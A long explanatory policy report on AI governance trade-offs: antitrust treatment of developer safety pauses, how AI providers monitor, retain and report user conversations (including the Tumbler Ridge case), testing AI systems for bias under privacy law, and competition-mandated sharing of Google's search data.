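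*The Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), a one-page summary from Senator Adam Schiff's office, lists price-fixing, market allocation, boycotts and monopolisation as conduct that "stays illegal". In the bill itself, the list of such conduct limits only the part about sharing information, not the part about delays. A price-fixing scheme disguised as a delay should still fail the exclusive-purpose test, but Congress could easily remove the doubt by applying the list to both parts.

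The bill also keeps the notices secret. The Justice Department could use them only to decide whether to seek an order against the companies, and it would have no discretion to release them. Hiding a dangerous capability makes sense, but this rule would also hide that competitors had agreed to hold back a product. Subscribers like those in *Buist* might never learn why their service had stopped improving. The bill could instead let the department publish who had agreed to a delay and for how long, without the technical details.

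Schiff's office lists Google and two technology trade associations among the bill's supporters, along with Encode AI, an advocacy group, and Health-ISAC, through which health organisations share information about threats. Google, which is also a defendant in *Buist*, said in a statement published by Senator Jim Banks's office (2026) that the bill would give the industry "clear rules of the road".

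### Exemption, guidance or regulation?

The best argument for an exemption is that guidance from federal agencies does not bind anyone else. Even if the Justice Department and the FTC promised not to challenge safety cooperation, the four subscribers could continue their case and state attorneys general could sue.

Just Security points to cybersecurity as a precedent. The agencies announced in April 2014 that antitrust law should not stop legitimate sharing of information about cyber threats, but enough doubt remained that Congress passed an exemption in December 2015. Just Security argues that the exemption made the law much clearer, but gives no figures for how much more companies shared afterwards. The precedent fits some parts of the new bill better than others, because the 2015 law protected companies sharing threat information and helping each other respond, which doesn't normally require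 competitors to hold back their products.

Most antitrust specialists consulted for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but saw value in guidance. The Chamber, a business lobby, did not name the contributors but says they come from across the political spectrum. One warned that industries have often used safety as a cover for anticompetitive standards. Another preferred guidance because the technology is changing quickly, and agencies can change or withdraw guidance more easily than Congress can amend a law.

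Guidance could help ordinary safety work a lot by clarifying that companies may share attack patterns and test methods, that they must not discuss prices or release dates, and how soon they can expect an answer about a new plan. But it can't overrule *Professional Engineers*. One of the Chamber's contributors also argued that agencies have neither the authority nor the expertise to trade competition for safety. If that is right, guidance will help companies that want to exchange warnings much more than those that want to pause.

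A third group prefers regulation. One contributor argued that the major developers have already shown that their incentives do not lead them to protect the public, so the government should set rules in advance. Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC under President Biden, told ABC News that self-regulation by large technology companies had been "a proven failure" and that Congress should legislate. Felstead, who also supports clearer guidance, thinks the cleanest solution would be a law requiring developers to stop at specified levels of capability, which companies could obey without conspiring with their competitors.

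Regulation is also a better way to impose a pause than an agreement among developers. It binds developers that would have refused to join, can include inspections and penalties without exposing anyone to an antitrust suit, and requires elected officials to defend the thresholds in public. Ferguson's objection that large companies may shape the rules to keep newcomers out still applies, but they would have to do so through a public process. The main drawback is that regulation takes time. Felstead considers legislation the least likely option in the near term, and Congress would have to settle the hard technical question of which capabilities should trigger a stop.

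The law should therefore treat sharing warnings and pausing development differently. Guidance could cover most warnings now, and a narrow exemption would protect companies from private lawsuits over them. Competition suffers little when two companies share information about an attacker. A pause can do customers a lot of harm, so if Congress doesn't want to order one itself, it should at least require a public official to approve any pause and set an end date.

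No American law could protect a worldwide pause by itself. The Anthropic Institute wanted developers in several countries to stop under the same conditions. European authorities could still apply Article 101 to an agreement that affected their market, even if Congress had exempted it. Nor would the exemption get a Chinese developer to join.

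## Does catching misuse require reading private conversations?

A developer has to find an attacker among its own users before it can warn a rival about them. Software can scan every conversation, but it can't reliably tell a real murder plan from a fictional one. A person usually has to read the conversations the software flags, and nearly all of them may be harmless.

### From a message to a police report

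OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes how the company looks for people who are planning violence. Automated systems scan what users write and how they behave. Some are classifiers, which sort messages into categories such as "threat" and "harmless". Others use hash matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known illegal images.

When a system flags a conversation, trained staff read it along with any relevant past activity. They can dismiss the flag, ban the user or pass the case to investigators, who assess the risk against set criteria. Banned users can appeal. OpenAI notifies the police if it finds an imminent and credible risk to other people.

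| Step | Material | Who sees it | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated scan | Messages, files and behaviour | Software | Moments, though the provider may keep the resulting score |
| Stored log | The whole conversation | Normally nobody | From 30 days to several years |
| Human review | The flagged exchange, its context and related activity | Reviewers, then investigators | As long as safety or the law requires at OpenAI; up to two years at Anthropic |
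| Ban and appeal | The evidence for the ban | Reviewers | As for human review |
| Police report | Messages the provider selects | Police, and perhaps a court | Outside the provider's control |

Under OpenAI's 2025 policy, ChatGPT directed suicidal users to professional help and the company did not report them to the police, according to dig.watch's *ChatGPT safety checks may trigger police action*.

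People also read chats for reasons unrelated to misuse. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) uses leaked documents to show that humans read ChatGPT users' prompts to improve OpenAI's models, and that some of those prompts contain sensitive personal details. Users therefore can't tell from limits on safety reviewers' access who else might read their chats.

Governments can demand stored chats too. OpenAI received 75 requests for the content of users' accounts in the second half of 2025 and disclosed data in response to 62 of them. In the next six months it received 146, according to OpenAI's *Trust & transparency*.

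### How long providers keep conversations

The main providers' published terms from 2025 differ considerably. Providers tend to delete exchanges sooner when they come through an API, which business customers usually use to connect their own software to a model.

| Provider | Consumer chats | API exchanges |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days | Up to 30 days |
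| Anthropic | Up to five years if the user allows training; otherwise until deletion, then up to 30 days | Up to 30 days |
| Google | 18 months by default, or up to three years if a human reviewer has seen them | 55 days |

Anthropic makes an exception for conversations flagged as breaking its rules, which it can keep for up to two years. It can keep the classifier's scores for up to seven years.

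Some businesses negotiate contracts for zero data retention, under which the provider doesn't store their exchanges after the model answers. A classifier can still scan each exchange as it happens and block it. But reviewers can't read the exchanges later, and nobody can connect 20 innocent-looking requests that an attacker spread over 20 days. Even under zero retention, Anthropic's terms let it keep safety scores and material it needs to comply with the law or combat misuse.

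Providers approve these contracts individually, so they partly replace monitoring conversations with vetting customers. This is sensible for a hospital with a known address and a legal department. It would work poorly for anonymous users, although they can already avoid monitoring by running an open-weight model on their own machines.

### Why most alarms are false

Suppose people have 100 million conversations with a chatbot, of which 100 are dangerous. A classifier catches 99% of the dangerous ones and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. It raises 99 true alarms and about 100,000 false ones, so only about one flagged conversation in 1,000 is dangerous. This happens even though the classifier is very accurate, because harmless conversations outnumber dangerous ones by a million to one.

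If the provider reported every alarm automatically, most of the reports would be about thriller writers and people who are furious with their boss, and the police would probably start ignoring them. The false alarms would also hurt people. OpenAI has cited the distress of an unexpected police visit as a reason not to report too readily.

Human review removes most of these errors, but it takes a lot of work. At five minutes each, the flagged conversations would take about 8,300 hours to read. ChatGPT users were sending around 2.5 billion messages a day in mid-2025, so a large provider could plausibly have 100 million conversations a day. It would then need more than 1,000 reviewers. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that cannot keep up with the disturbing content.

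Suppose the reviewers escalate 95% of the dangerous conversations and 1% of the harmless ones. Investigators would receive 94 dangerous cases and 1,000 harmless ones. If the investigators were equally accurate, they would send the police 89 real threats and 10 false ones. This assumes each stage makes mistakes independently, which is optimistic, because a murder scene realistic enough to fool the classifier may also fool the reviewer.

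Reviewing conversations in stages makes police reports far more reliable, but strangers still read about 100,000 harmless conversations. A stricter classifier that wrongly flagged only 0.01% would cut that to 10,000. If it also caught only 70% of the dangerous conversations, 30 dangerous conversations would go unread. A better classifier could reduce these errors, but the provider would still have to choose between them.

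Routine reporting works better when the evidence is clearer. US law requires providers to report apparent child sexual abuse material to a national clearinghouse, NCMEC, and a hash match with a known image is rarely wrong. OpenAI made 126,597 such reports in the first half of 2026. It may submit several reports about the same user or image, so this figure isn't a count of offenders.

No equivalent federal duty covers threats of violence. OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026 (Constantin, 2026, *ChatGPT teen safety*). But Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, points out that the company gave no baseline for this figure. To interpret it, outsiders would need to know how many conversations staff read and how many referrals the police found credible. Those would be the most useful numbers to include in OpenAI's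 first Community Safety Report, planned for early 2027.

Anthropic has disclosed less about when it contacts the police. *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* (Brinsa, 2026) says the company reported two Claude conversations within six weeks but has published no threshold for doing so.

### What OpenAI knew before Tumbler Ridge

On 10 February 2026 an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and then herself. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account eight months earlier without telling the police.

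OpenAI's vice president of global policy explained the decision in a letter to Canada's AI minister (O'Leary, 2026). An automated system had detected the account in June 2025 and a human had reviewed it, but the company had not identified "credible and imminent planning". The shooter then opened a second account. OpenAI has a system for catching banned users who return, but the company discovered this account only after her name became public.

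O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had since made its criteria more flexible, because a user planning violence may not mention a target, a weapon or a date. Under the new criteria, OpenAI would have reported the account. It had begun revising the criteria "several months" before the letter, so the new ones may have been in place before the shooting. If so, rechecking old bans against them might have led to a report in time. Rechecking is a good reason to keep flagged conversations longer, but it doesn't justify keeping other users' conversations.

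The victims' lawyers say that the reviewers did recognise the danger. Families filed seven lawsuits in April, and people who were at the school filed 30 more in September. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) reports the plaintiffs' allegation that OpenAI's investigators recommended alerting the Royal Canadian Mounted Police and that the team responsible for public relations overruled them. OpenAI's strategy chief, Jason Kwon, says it is "absolutely false" that the head of that team was involved, and denies that public relations played any part.

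If the plaintiffs are right, OpenAI had already found and read the conversations, so it needed a better way to decide what to do about them, not more monitoring. Tim Marple, a former OpenAI investigator, told Bond that the case exposes the risk of letting companies regulate themselves instead of requiring them to report violent threats. A legal duty to report would make it harder for companies to suppress a warning, but heavy penalties for failing to report would encourage them to report thousands of harmless users. Requiring companies to have qualified staff decide promptly whether to report, and record their reasons, would avoid much of that over-reporting.

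British Columbia has also sued, asserting that "one telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the tragedy" (Owen, 2026, *B.C. sues OpenAI*). A call might have prevented it, because officers could have combined a warning from OpenAI with what they already knew. The RCMP had previously visited the home over mental-health concerns and had once seized guns there, which a court later returned to their owner. But nobody can say whether officers would have acted on a warning eight months before the attack.

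OpenAI's privacy argument for secrecy after the shooting is less persuasive. The province's attorney general said the company had refused to share the shooter's chat history (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*). OpenAI is also challenging an order from the province's own privacy regulator to hand over documents (The Canadian Press, 2026, *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting*).

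On 3 December, Jacqueline Scott Corley, a federal judge in California, ordered that the chat logs be released on 8 December, except for advice on weapons and explosives. OpenAI had resisted disclosing the logs, which would also reveal its own conduct. The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) reports that the company had invoked British Columbia's privacy law and the police investigation. Corley noted that neither the police nor the province had asked for secrecy, and that nobody in British Columbia had claimed a privacy interest.

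The ruling could also affect living users. Corley found that OpenAI had not shown that the Stored Communications Act, a US law that restricts the disclosure of electronic messages, applies to ChatGPT. If other courts conclude that the law doesn't apply, people may have less legal protection for what they tell a chatbot than for what they write in an email.

OpenAI asked the court in September to dismiss the victims' lawsuits (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*).

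### A report that led to an arrest

In another case, OpenAI did report a user to the FBI, a 25-year-old Florida man who had told ChatGPT in detail how he would rape and kill his former girlfriend. IT之家's *佛州一男子向ChatGPT描述“杀害前女友”计划，OpenAI报案了* (2026) reports that in May federal agents gave the local sheriff two months of his messages. The police found that he had also been harassing the woman, and arrested him. In August he pleaded guilty to three charges and received eight years' probation.

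The report may have saved her life. But he began confiding in ChatGPT in March and wrote that he would kill her by the end of the month, so the sheriff may not have received the messages until after that deadline. It isn't clear whether OpenAI or the FBI caused the delay.

The case also shows how hard it is to judge a threat from a transcript. The man told ChatGPT that he had bought several guns, but his lawyer later said he owned none (박, 2026, *챗GPT에 살해 계획 털어놓은 美 남성 오픈AI 신고로 체포*). The police file contained his messages without ChatGPT's replies. Leaving out the replies reduces what the police see, but it could also hide that a user and a chatbot were writing a story together. Here the woman's screenshots supplied the missing context.

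### When a court stops deletion

A court can override a company's promise to delete user data. In May 2025 a federal magistrate judge, Ona Wang, ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT logs it would otherwise have deleted, including chats that users had deleted. The New York Times, which is suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, had argued that deleted chats might contain evidence that ChatGPT reproduced Times articles.

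The order covered consumer accounts and most API customers. It did not cover ChatGPT's enterprise and education customers or API customers with zero-retention contracts. OpenAI's duty to preserve new chats ended on 26 September 2025, but the company still had to keep those it had already saved.

The dispute then moved from keeping chats to handing them over. In November Wang ordered OpenAI to produce 20 million chats with identifying details removed, and a district judge upheld the order in January 2026. OpenAI had objected that 99.99% of them had nothing to do with the case. By that figure, about 2,000 of the chats given to the newspaper's side would be relevant. Removing names also offers limited protection to someone who has described an unusual illness or a messy divorce.

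A court needs access to evidence, and a company accused of copying shouldn't be able to let that evidence be deleted. But much of the loss of privacy fell on users who had nothing to do with the lawsuit. OpenAI could not have preserved chats it had never stored, which is the main advantage of zero retention over a promise to delete later. Competition law can also put stored chats at risk, because it can require companies to share user data.

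### Unpublished research in the logs

Researchers have a particular reason to worry about who can see their chats. In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing about his unpublished work with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. He had also used OpenAI's coding tool in the preceding two months. According to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026), OpenAI denies having seen the work and says his prompts to the tool could not have influenced its model.

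The same month, Anthropic announced that its Claude agents had found an enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the basis of a widely used gene-editing tool. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a former doctoral researcher at the University of Copenhagen, called it "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. CNN's *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (2026) adds that Mestre did not allege deliberate copying. Anthropic said it had not trained Claude on user transcripts and that its biology team could not access them, according to The New York Times' *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026).

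Two teams can easily reach the same result when they work on a similar problem with similar tools, and neither case proves that anyone misused a chat. But the researchers can't check the denials. Anthropic's 2025 consumer terms allow training on chats if the user permits it, so the published terms don't show whether anyone misused a chat either.

The companies' records could settle more of the dispute. Access logs would show whether staff had opened the researchers' chats, and training records would show whether the model had learned from them. An outside evaluator could inspect both without publishing anybody's research. Neither set of records would show whether an idea had spread by word of mouth, which is closer to what Buckmaster alleges.

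Misuse monitoring makes these suspicions harder to dispel, because a provider that needs to read some chats can't promise that nobody will read any. The provider can still assure users that only safety staff have access, record each time staff open a chat, and let outsiders check the record.

### Checking who the user is

Identity checks can reduce how many private conversations AI companies read to catch misuse. Since April 2025, OpenAI has required some API customers to verify their identity with government ID before using its most advanced models. In 2026, it added identity checks for people who want fewer restrictions on cybersecurity work.

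If only verified security professionals can use a model's hacking abilities, the provider has far fewer conversations to monitor for hacking. With 1 million conversations instead of 100 million, the classifier in the earlier example would raise about 1,000 false alarms instead of 100,000. Verification also makes bans harder to evade. The Tumbler Ridge shooter would probably have found it harder to open a second account if ChatGPT had required proof of identity.

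But requiring identification from every user would sacrifice a lot of privacy for that. Some people ask chatbots about abuse, sexuality or illness because they don't have to give their names. Identity documents also attract thieves. In October 2025 the chat service Discord disclosed that a breach at a contractor might have exposed photos of identity documents from about 70,000 users, who had submitted them to appeal decisions about their age.

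OpenAI uses a less intrusive method to identify teenagers. It estimates a user's age from behaviour and other signals, and adults it mistakes for teenagers can confirm their age through a company called Persona, as Constantin reports. Most adults never have to show a document, but the system still has to analyse their behaviour.

An identity check also provides little evidence of what someone intends to do. The Florida man would probably have passed one. Checks are most useful for restricting access to abilities that few people need and that could do great damage, and least useful for finding one violent person among ordinary users.

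### What Clio can and can't find

*Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes a method Anthropic developed to study how people use Claude without staff reading individual conversations. Claude first summarises each conversation, leaving out personal details. Software then groups similar summaries, and Claude writes a title and description for each group. Clio discards groups that contain too few conversations or users, and Claude checks the remaining descriptions for private information. Analysts see groups such as "help with job applications", arranged under broader topics.

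The researchers tested Clio on thousands of artificial conversations whose topics they already knew, and it reconstructed the mix of topics with 94% accuracy. Clio also uncovered a network of accounts that used similar prompts to produce spam for search engines, and Anthropic removed the network. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, so a reviewer reading them one at a time would probably have missed the abuse.

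Clio is much less suited to finding one dangerous person, because of the same features that protect privacy. Suppose 300 accounts send nearly identical requests for spam, while one user describes a plan to attack a school. The spam forms a large, distinctive group, but the plan is either in a group too small for analysts to see or grouped with thousands of conversations about violent films and crime novels. The summary may also omit the school's name and the date, which an investigator would need to judge the threat.

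The privacy protection has limits too. Software still processes the full text of every conversation that Clio analyses, and Claude can fail to remove an identifying detail. Anthropic also had to trace the pattern to particular accounts to act against the spam network.

Clio can still help the search for dangerous individuals by improving the classifiers. Tamkin and colleagues compared Clio's groups of conversations with those that Anthropic's classifiers had flagged, and found that the classifiers tended to flag some kinds of harmless conversation, such as job seekers asking for help with their CVs. Correcting such errors would mean that reviewers read fewer innocent people's conversations.

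## Can AI systems be checked for bias without collecting sensitive data?

Anthropic could see that its classifiers wrongly flagged job seekers, because the conversations were about jobs. The same conversations wouldn't show whether the classifiers flag Muslims more often than Christians. To find out, Anthropic would need to know its users' religion, a kind of information that privacy law restricts companies from collecting.

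### An error rate nobody can see

Suppose a bank uses an AI system to decide 10,000 loan applications.

| Group | Applicants | Wrong decisions | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9,000 | 360 | 4% |
| B | 1,000 | 120 | 12% |
| Everyone | 10,000 | 480 | 4.8% |

The system is right 95.2% of the time, but its error rate is three times as high for group B as for group A. If the bank doesn't know who belongs to which group, it sees only 480 mistakes and can't tell that a quarter of them fell on a tenth of the applicants. It could even make the system worse for group B while trying to improve it. An update that cut group A's error rate from 4% to 3% and raised group B's from 12% to 15% would reduce the total to 420 mistakes, and the bank would think the system had improved.

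Keeping race out of a system doesn't prevent racial disparities. The IRS, the US tax agency, chooses whom to audit without knowing anyone's race. *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (Elzayn, Smith and colleagues, 2024) nevertheless found that it audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of everyone else. The study used more than 148 million tax returns and about 780,000 audits (Stanford HAI, *IRS Disproportionately Audits Black Taxpayers*). Most of the disparity came from audits conducted by mail, and the researchers suspected an algorithm that flags possible problems on a return and generates a letter (SIEPR, *IRS Disproportionately Audits Black Taxpayers*). A higher audit rate is not the same as a higher error rate, but researchers had to measure the disparity before anyone could assess whether it was justified.

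### Why the law restricts the labels

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) forbids organisations from processing "special categories" of personal data unless an exception applies. These include racial or ethnic origin, political opinions, religious beliefs, trade-union membership, health and sexual orientation, according to the notes to the EU AI Act's *Article 4a*. Sex is not a special category, so a bank can compare its errors for men and women under the ordinary rules for personal data. Comparing disabled and non-disabled applicants usually requires health data and therefore an exception.

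These categories get extra protection because people can lose their jobs, or suffer worse, if the data leaks. Data-protection law also relies on data minimisation, the principle that an organisation should collect and keep only the data it needs for its purpose. A bank doesn't need to know an applicant's race to process a loan, but to check its loan system for racial bias, it has to know, or at least estimate, the race of many applicants.

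### Data minimisation in the US government

The US government has restricted its own data collection since the Privacy Act of 1974, which Congress passed after Watergate, partly to prevent a central database on citizens. In 2021, President Biden ordered agencies to check their programmes for racial disparities. Gupta, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *The Privacy-Bias Tradeoff*, studied how the restrictions affected this bias testing. They examined ten large agencies that handle claims from the public, such as tax refunds and farm subsidies. They also read 531 public comments and all 25 available plans that agencies had filed in response to the order.

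None of the ten agencies systematically collected demographic data that it could link to how its programmes performed. Legal barriers prevented four of them from collecting such data for some or all programmes. The housing department recorded race only for people who received its disaster grants, so it couldn't tell whether it was rejecting some groups more often. Of the 25 plans, 21 listed missing demographic data as an obstacle, but 13 offered at most a partial or generic remedy.

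Fewer than a third of the farmers who received money from a $25 billion aid scheme reported their race. Agriculture department staff guessed the race of most of the others from their appearance because the department's software still required an entry, although a 2011 departmental regulation had banned the practice. Privacy law had little to do with this failure, and better software would have prevented it.

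Some organisations also used privacy as an excuse. Gupta and colleagues found evidence that organisations sometimes resisted collecting data because they feared lawsuits or bad publicity if the data revealed bias. When the US consumer finance regulator planned to publish mortgage data, it noted that lenders who warned of privacy risks had offered little evidence for them.

Almost all the public comments favoured more data, which Gupta and colleagues take as a sign of broad agreement. The comments are weak evidence of public opinion, because people who answer a government request about racial equity probably care about it more than most. Tax experts in the same study feared that some people would stop filing returns if the form included a question about race.

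### What agencies have done since

For a while the government moved towards collecting more demographic data. In March 2024 it revised its standards for recording race and ethnicity for the first time since 1997, adding a category for people of Middle Eastern or North African origin. The federal advisory committee NAIAC cited the study in *Data Challenges and Privacy Protections for Safeguarding Civil Rights in Government* (2024).

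In 2025, the Trump administration ordered agencies to end their equity plans, and KFF's *Disappearing Federal Data* (2025) found that agencies had since removed racial breakdowns from some health statistics, including infant mortality. The Williams Institute, a research centre at UCLA, counts 360 federal data collections that have dropped at least one question on sexual orientation or gender identity. Agencies made most of these cuts through a procedure for "non-substantive" changes, without asking for public comment. Adding a question normally requires a public notice and comment period, so it is much easier to stop collecting such data than to start.

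The new race standards are also in doubt. The Census Bureau will use the 1997 questions in its 2027 national survey, and agencies now have until March 2027 to adopt the new standards, according to Talking Points Memo's *Census Bureau Quietly Scraps Plan for Improved Data Collection* (2026). Anyone testing an AI system with data in the old format won't be able to see how it treats people of Middle Eastern origin.

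Private employers may soon report less too. Since 1966, companies with at least 100 employees have had to tell the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) each year how many men, women and members of each racial group they employ in each of ten job categories. On 21 July 2026 the commission voted 2–1 to propose ending this requirement. Comments closed on 24 August, and the commission appears not to have issued a final rule by early December. Colorado has passed a law that requires employers to file these reports with the state from July 2027, whatever the federal government decides (Littler, 2026).

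### The AI Act's permission

The EU, by contrast, has widened permission to use sensitive data for bias checks. The original AI Act let providers of high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or lending, process special categories of data to detect and correct bias. In July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the digital omnibus on AI, replaced that provision with Article 4a. The new article also covers organisations that use high-risk systems, and the providers and users of all other AI systems and models. The regulation's preamble gives the example of a tool that scores applications for public permits, which could shut some groups out of a service without counting as high-risk.

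An organisation that relies on Article 4a must meet six conditions:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job.
- Technical measures limit reuse of the data and protect it, for example by replacing names with codes.
- Only authorised people bound by confidentiality can see the data, and the organisation documents their access.
- No other party receives the data or gets access to it.
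- The organisation deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
- Its records explain why it strictly needed sensitive data.

In January, Europe's data-protection authorities asked for the permission to remain limited to what is strictly necessary (National Law Review, 2026), and the final text keeps that limit.

Of the conditions, the ban on access by other parties causes the most difficulty for AI oversight. Read literally, it stops a bank from giving an outside evaluator the labelled records needed to check the bank's own bias test. The evaluator could send the bank its test program and receive only the error rates, but would then have to trust that the bank ran the program on the right records. The deletion rule also makes oversight harder, because a bank that corrects its system in March and updates it in September may have to collect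 the labels again.

Article 4a also permits bias tests without requiring them. The duty to look for bias in high-risk systems applies from December 2027 for uses such as hiring and lending, and from August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The omnibus creates no such duty for other systems. Companies without this duty can therefore choose not to test, and any company that wants to test still has to persuade people to answer questions about sensitive traits.

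### Substitutes for asking everyone

A company can infer a sensitive trait instead of collecting it. For example, software can guess a person's race from their surname and postcode, using public statistics. This costs little and covers nearly everyone, but wrong guesses make the comparison between groups less accurate. Suppose a bank's AI system makes errors on 4% of the 9,000 people in group A and 12% of the 1,000 people in group B, and the guessing software mislabels 5% of group A as B and 20% of group B as A. The people labelled B are then 800 members of B, with 96 errors, and 450 members of A, with 18 errors, so their error rate is about 9.1%. The rate for people labelled A is about 4.2%. The bank would therefore measure an error rate for B about 2.2 times that for A, when the true rate is three times as high.

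That calculation assumes that wrong guesses are unrelated to wrong decisions. If the software mainly recognises members of group B who live in segregated neighbourhoods, and the bank's system treats those neighbourhoods worst, the estimate could be too high instead. Because of this uncertainty, Elzayn and colleagues estimated a range instead of a single figure. They also checked their guesses against North Carolina voter records, in which voters had stated their race. Few companies have records this good for checking their own guesses.

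A voluntary sample uses people's own answers instead of guesses about their group. If 1,000 of the bank's applicants answered, and they were a random cross-section, about 100 would belong to group B. The bank would expect 12 errors among them, but with that result the true error rate could plausibly be between about 6% and 18%. That estimate is enough to signal a possible problem but too imprecise to show whether a correction has worked. In practice, volunteers are not a random cross-section, and minority groups often respond less.

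A trusted third party can hold the sensitive data so that the company never sees it. The US Social Security Administration works with the Census Bureau to match its records to people's survey answers. Gupta and colleagues recommend that agencies keep such data with a separate team that has no say over anyone's claim. At the Treasury, for instance, economists would see race but auditors would not. Linking the records still requires legal permission, and holding the data makes the third party an attractive target for theft.

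Encrypted computation could let the bank and the third party calculate error rates by group without seeing each other's records. This exposes less data than the other methods, but someone must already hold the group labels, and any errors in them remain. Gupta and colleagues think such techniques are unlikely to be a complete solution.

| Method | Main source of error | Who learns a person's trait |
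|---|---|---|
| Inference | Wrong guesses | Nobody for certain, but the company holds a guess the person never agreed to |
| Voluntary sample | Few answers from small groups, and people who refuse may differ | Whoever runs the survey |
| Trusted third party | Records that don't match | The third party |
| Encrypted computation | Whatever errors the labels already contain | Nobody new |

Most companies could sensibly start with inference as a cheap first check, then pay for a proper survey if it suggests bias. The survey needs far fewer people than the full customer base, just enough from each group to measure the gap. Volunteers can also give explicit consent, a separate exception under the GDPR, so the survey need not depend on Article 4a.

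### Differential privacy and small groups

Even a table of error rates can reveal information about individuals. If a bank publishes results for a village's only two Sikh applicants, each can work out what happened to the other. Differential privacy protects against this by adding random noise to the results. A method is differentially private if, for any two datasets that differ by one person's record, the probability of any result differs by at most a factor of e^ε, sometimes with a small extra allowance. With ε = 0.1, the factor is about 1.11, so the result reveals very little about whether any particular person was in the data.

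To publish a count at ε = 0.1, the standard method adds random noise that shifts the count up or down by 10 on average. In the bank's case, a shift of 10 changes group A's rate by 0.1 percentage points, group B's by 1 point, and the rate for a group of 50 people by 20 points. If six of those 50 people had suffered errors, a true rate of 12%, the published rate could easily be zero or 32%. The noise is the same size for every group because each person gets the same protection, so the smallest groups get the least reliable results. The bank could add less noise, which weakens the protection, or merge small groups, which hides the differences between them.

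Developers also use differential privacy to train models, so that nobody can extract individual records from them. During training, each record pulls the model towards fitting that record better. Private training caps the strength of each pull and then adds noise to the total. A model usually fits a small group worse at first, so that group's records pull harder and lose more to the cap. If 90 records from group A each pull with strength 0.8 and 10 from group B each pull with strength 4, group B supplies 40 of the total of 112, or 36%. A cap of 1 reduces that to 10 of 82, or 12%, and the model learns much less about group B.

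Experiments have confirmed the effect. Cresswell cites a 2019 study in which private training widened the accuracy gap between groups, and work from 2021 and 2023 that identified the cap as the main cause. This is mildly encouraging, because a developer can change how the cap works without giving up the noise. These studies don't show how large the effect is in the biggest current models.

Correcting for bias can also weaken privacy. Models trained to be fair tend to memorise more from under-represented groups, which makes it easier to detect that these groups' records were in the training data. According to Cresswell, fairness training can protect people against ordinary membership inference attacks, but it makes them more vulnerable to attacks that take into account which group a person belongs to. Leaving a vulnerable group out of the training data doesn't help, because the vulnerability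 moves to another group.

### Can the labels be used to discriminate?

A list of customers by religion can be used to find bias, but also to persecute people. Congress had a milder version of this worry in 1974, when it severely restricted lenders' power to ask applicants about race so that lenders couldn't use the answer to reject them.

In its proposal, the EEOC's majority argues instead that the reports may promote discrimination and burden employers (Greene (2026), in *Trump Administration Moves to Stop Collecting Demographic Data on U.S. Workers*). The commission's chair, Andrea Lucas, thinks that employers who have to count workers by race may start hiring by race to improve the numbers, according to Olson and Savage (2026), in *US civil rights agency moves to end demographic data collection*. Kalpana Kotagal, who cast the vote against the change, said it would cripple the commission's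 ability to protect workers. Former officials quoted in Bricker's *EEOC Votes To Rescind Data Reporting Requirements* (2026) add that employers would lose an early warning of discrimination in their own workplaces.

Lucas's concern is plausible, since people do adjust their decisions to improve the numbers they have to report. But an employer usually has a fair idea of its workers' race and sex without the reports. Ending them would deprive the regulator of the figures, while a biased manager would still know about as much as before. The IRS audits are another reason not to rely on ignorance, because auditors who didn't know anyone's race still produced a large racial disparity.

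The fear of persecution is harder to address. Separate teams, deletion dates and bans on reuse protect people while the organisation follows its own rules, but a later government could change those rules and demand any data that still exists. This is a good reason to survey a sample instead of labelling every customer, and to delete the answers afterwards, even if that makes the next test more expensive.

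## What happens to privacy when competition law forces companies to share data?

Authorities in the United States and Europe have ordered Google to share some of its data on what people search for with competitors, now including AI companies. A bank that surveys a sample of its customers about race or religion can delete the answers once it has fixed its lending system, but Google has a commercial reason to keep its search data, which helps it stay ahead of rivals.

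### Why search data protects Google

Google can learn a lot from one user's searches. Ted, a privacy researcher whom the European Commission paid to help design its data-sharing rules, gives an example in *How and why Google will share anonymized search data with their competitors*. Ted typed "grand prix", clicked on nothing, and then typed "grand prix attack". Ted left the first chess site after 1.5 seconds but stayed on the second for 38 seconds. Google could learn from this that some people who type "grand prix" want chess instead of motor racing, and that the second site was more useful.

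Google has about 90% of the search market and Microsoft's Bing about 5%, so Google learns from far more searches. This improves its results, which keeps users from switching, and their searches improve the results further. A rival can hire good engineers but can't easily buy this record of past searches.

AI chatbots also search the web, usually to find recent information. The Commission thinks Google's chatbots do this better than ChatGPT or Claude because they benefit from Google's search data, according to the trade publication PPC Land. The Commission wants to stop Google's advantage in search from spreading to AI. But OpenAI has declared 159.1 million monthly ChatGPT users in the EU, so it can collect plenty of search data itself. Google's data would probably help smaller companies more.

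### The American remedies

In August 2024, US federal judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search. On 2 September 2025, he ordered the company to share parts of its search index and data on how people use its results, but not its advertising data. Rivals pay only Google's marginal cost of supplying the data.

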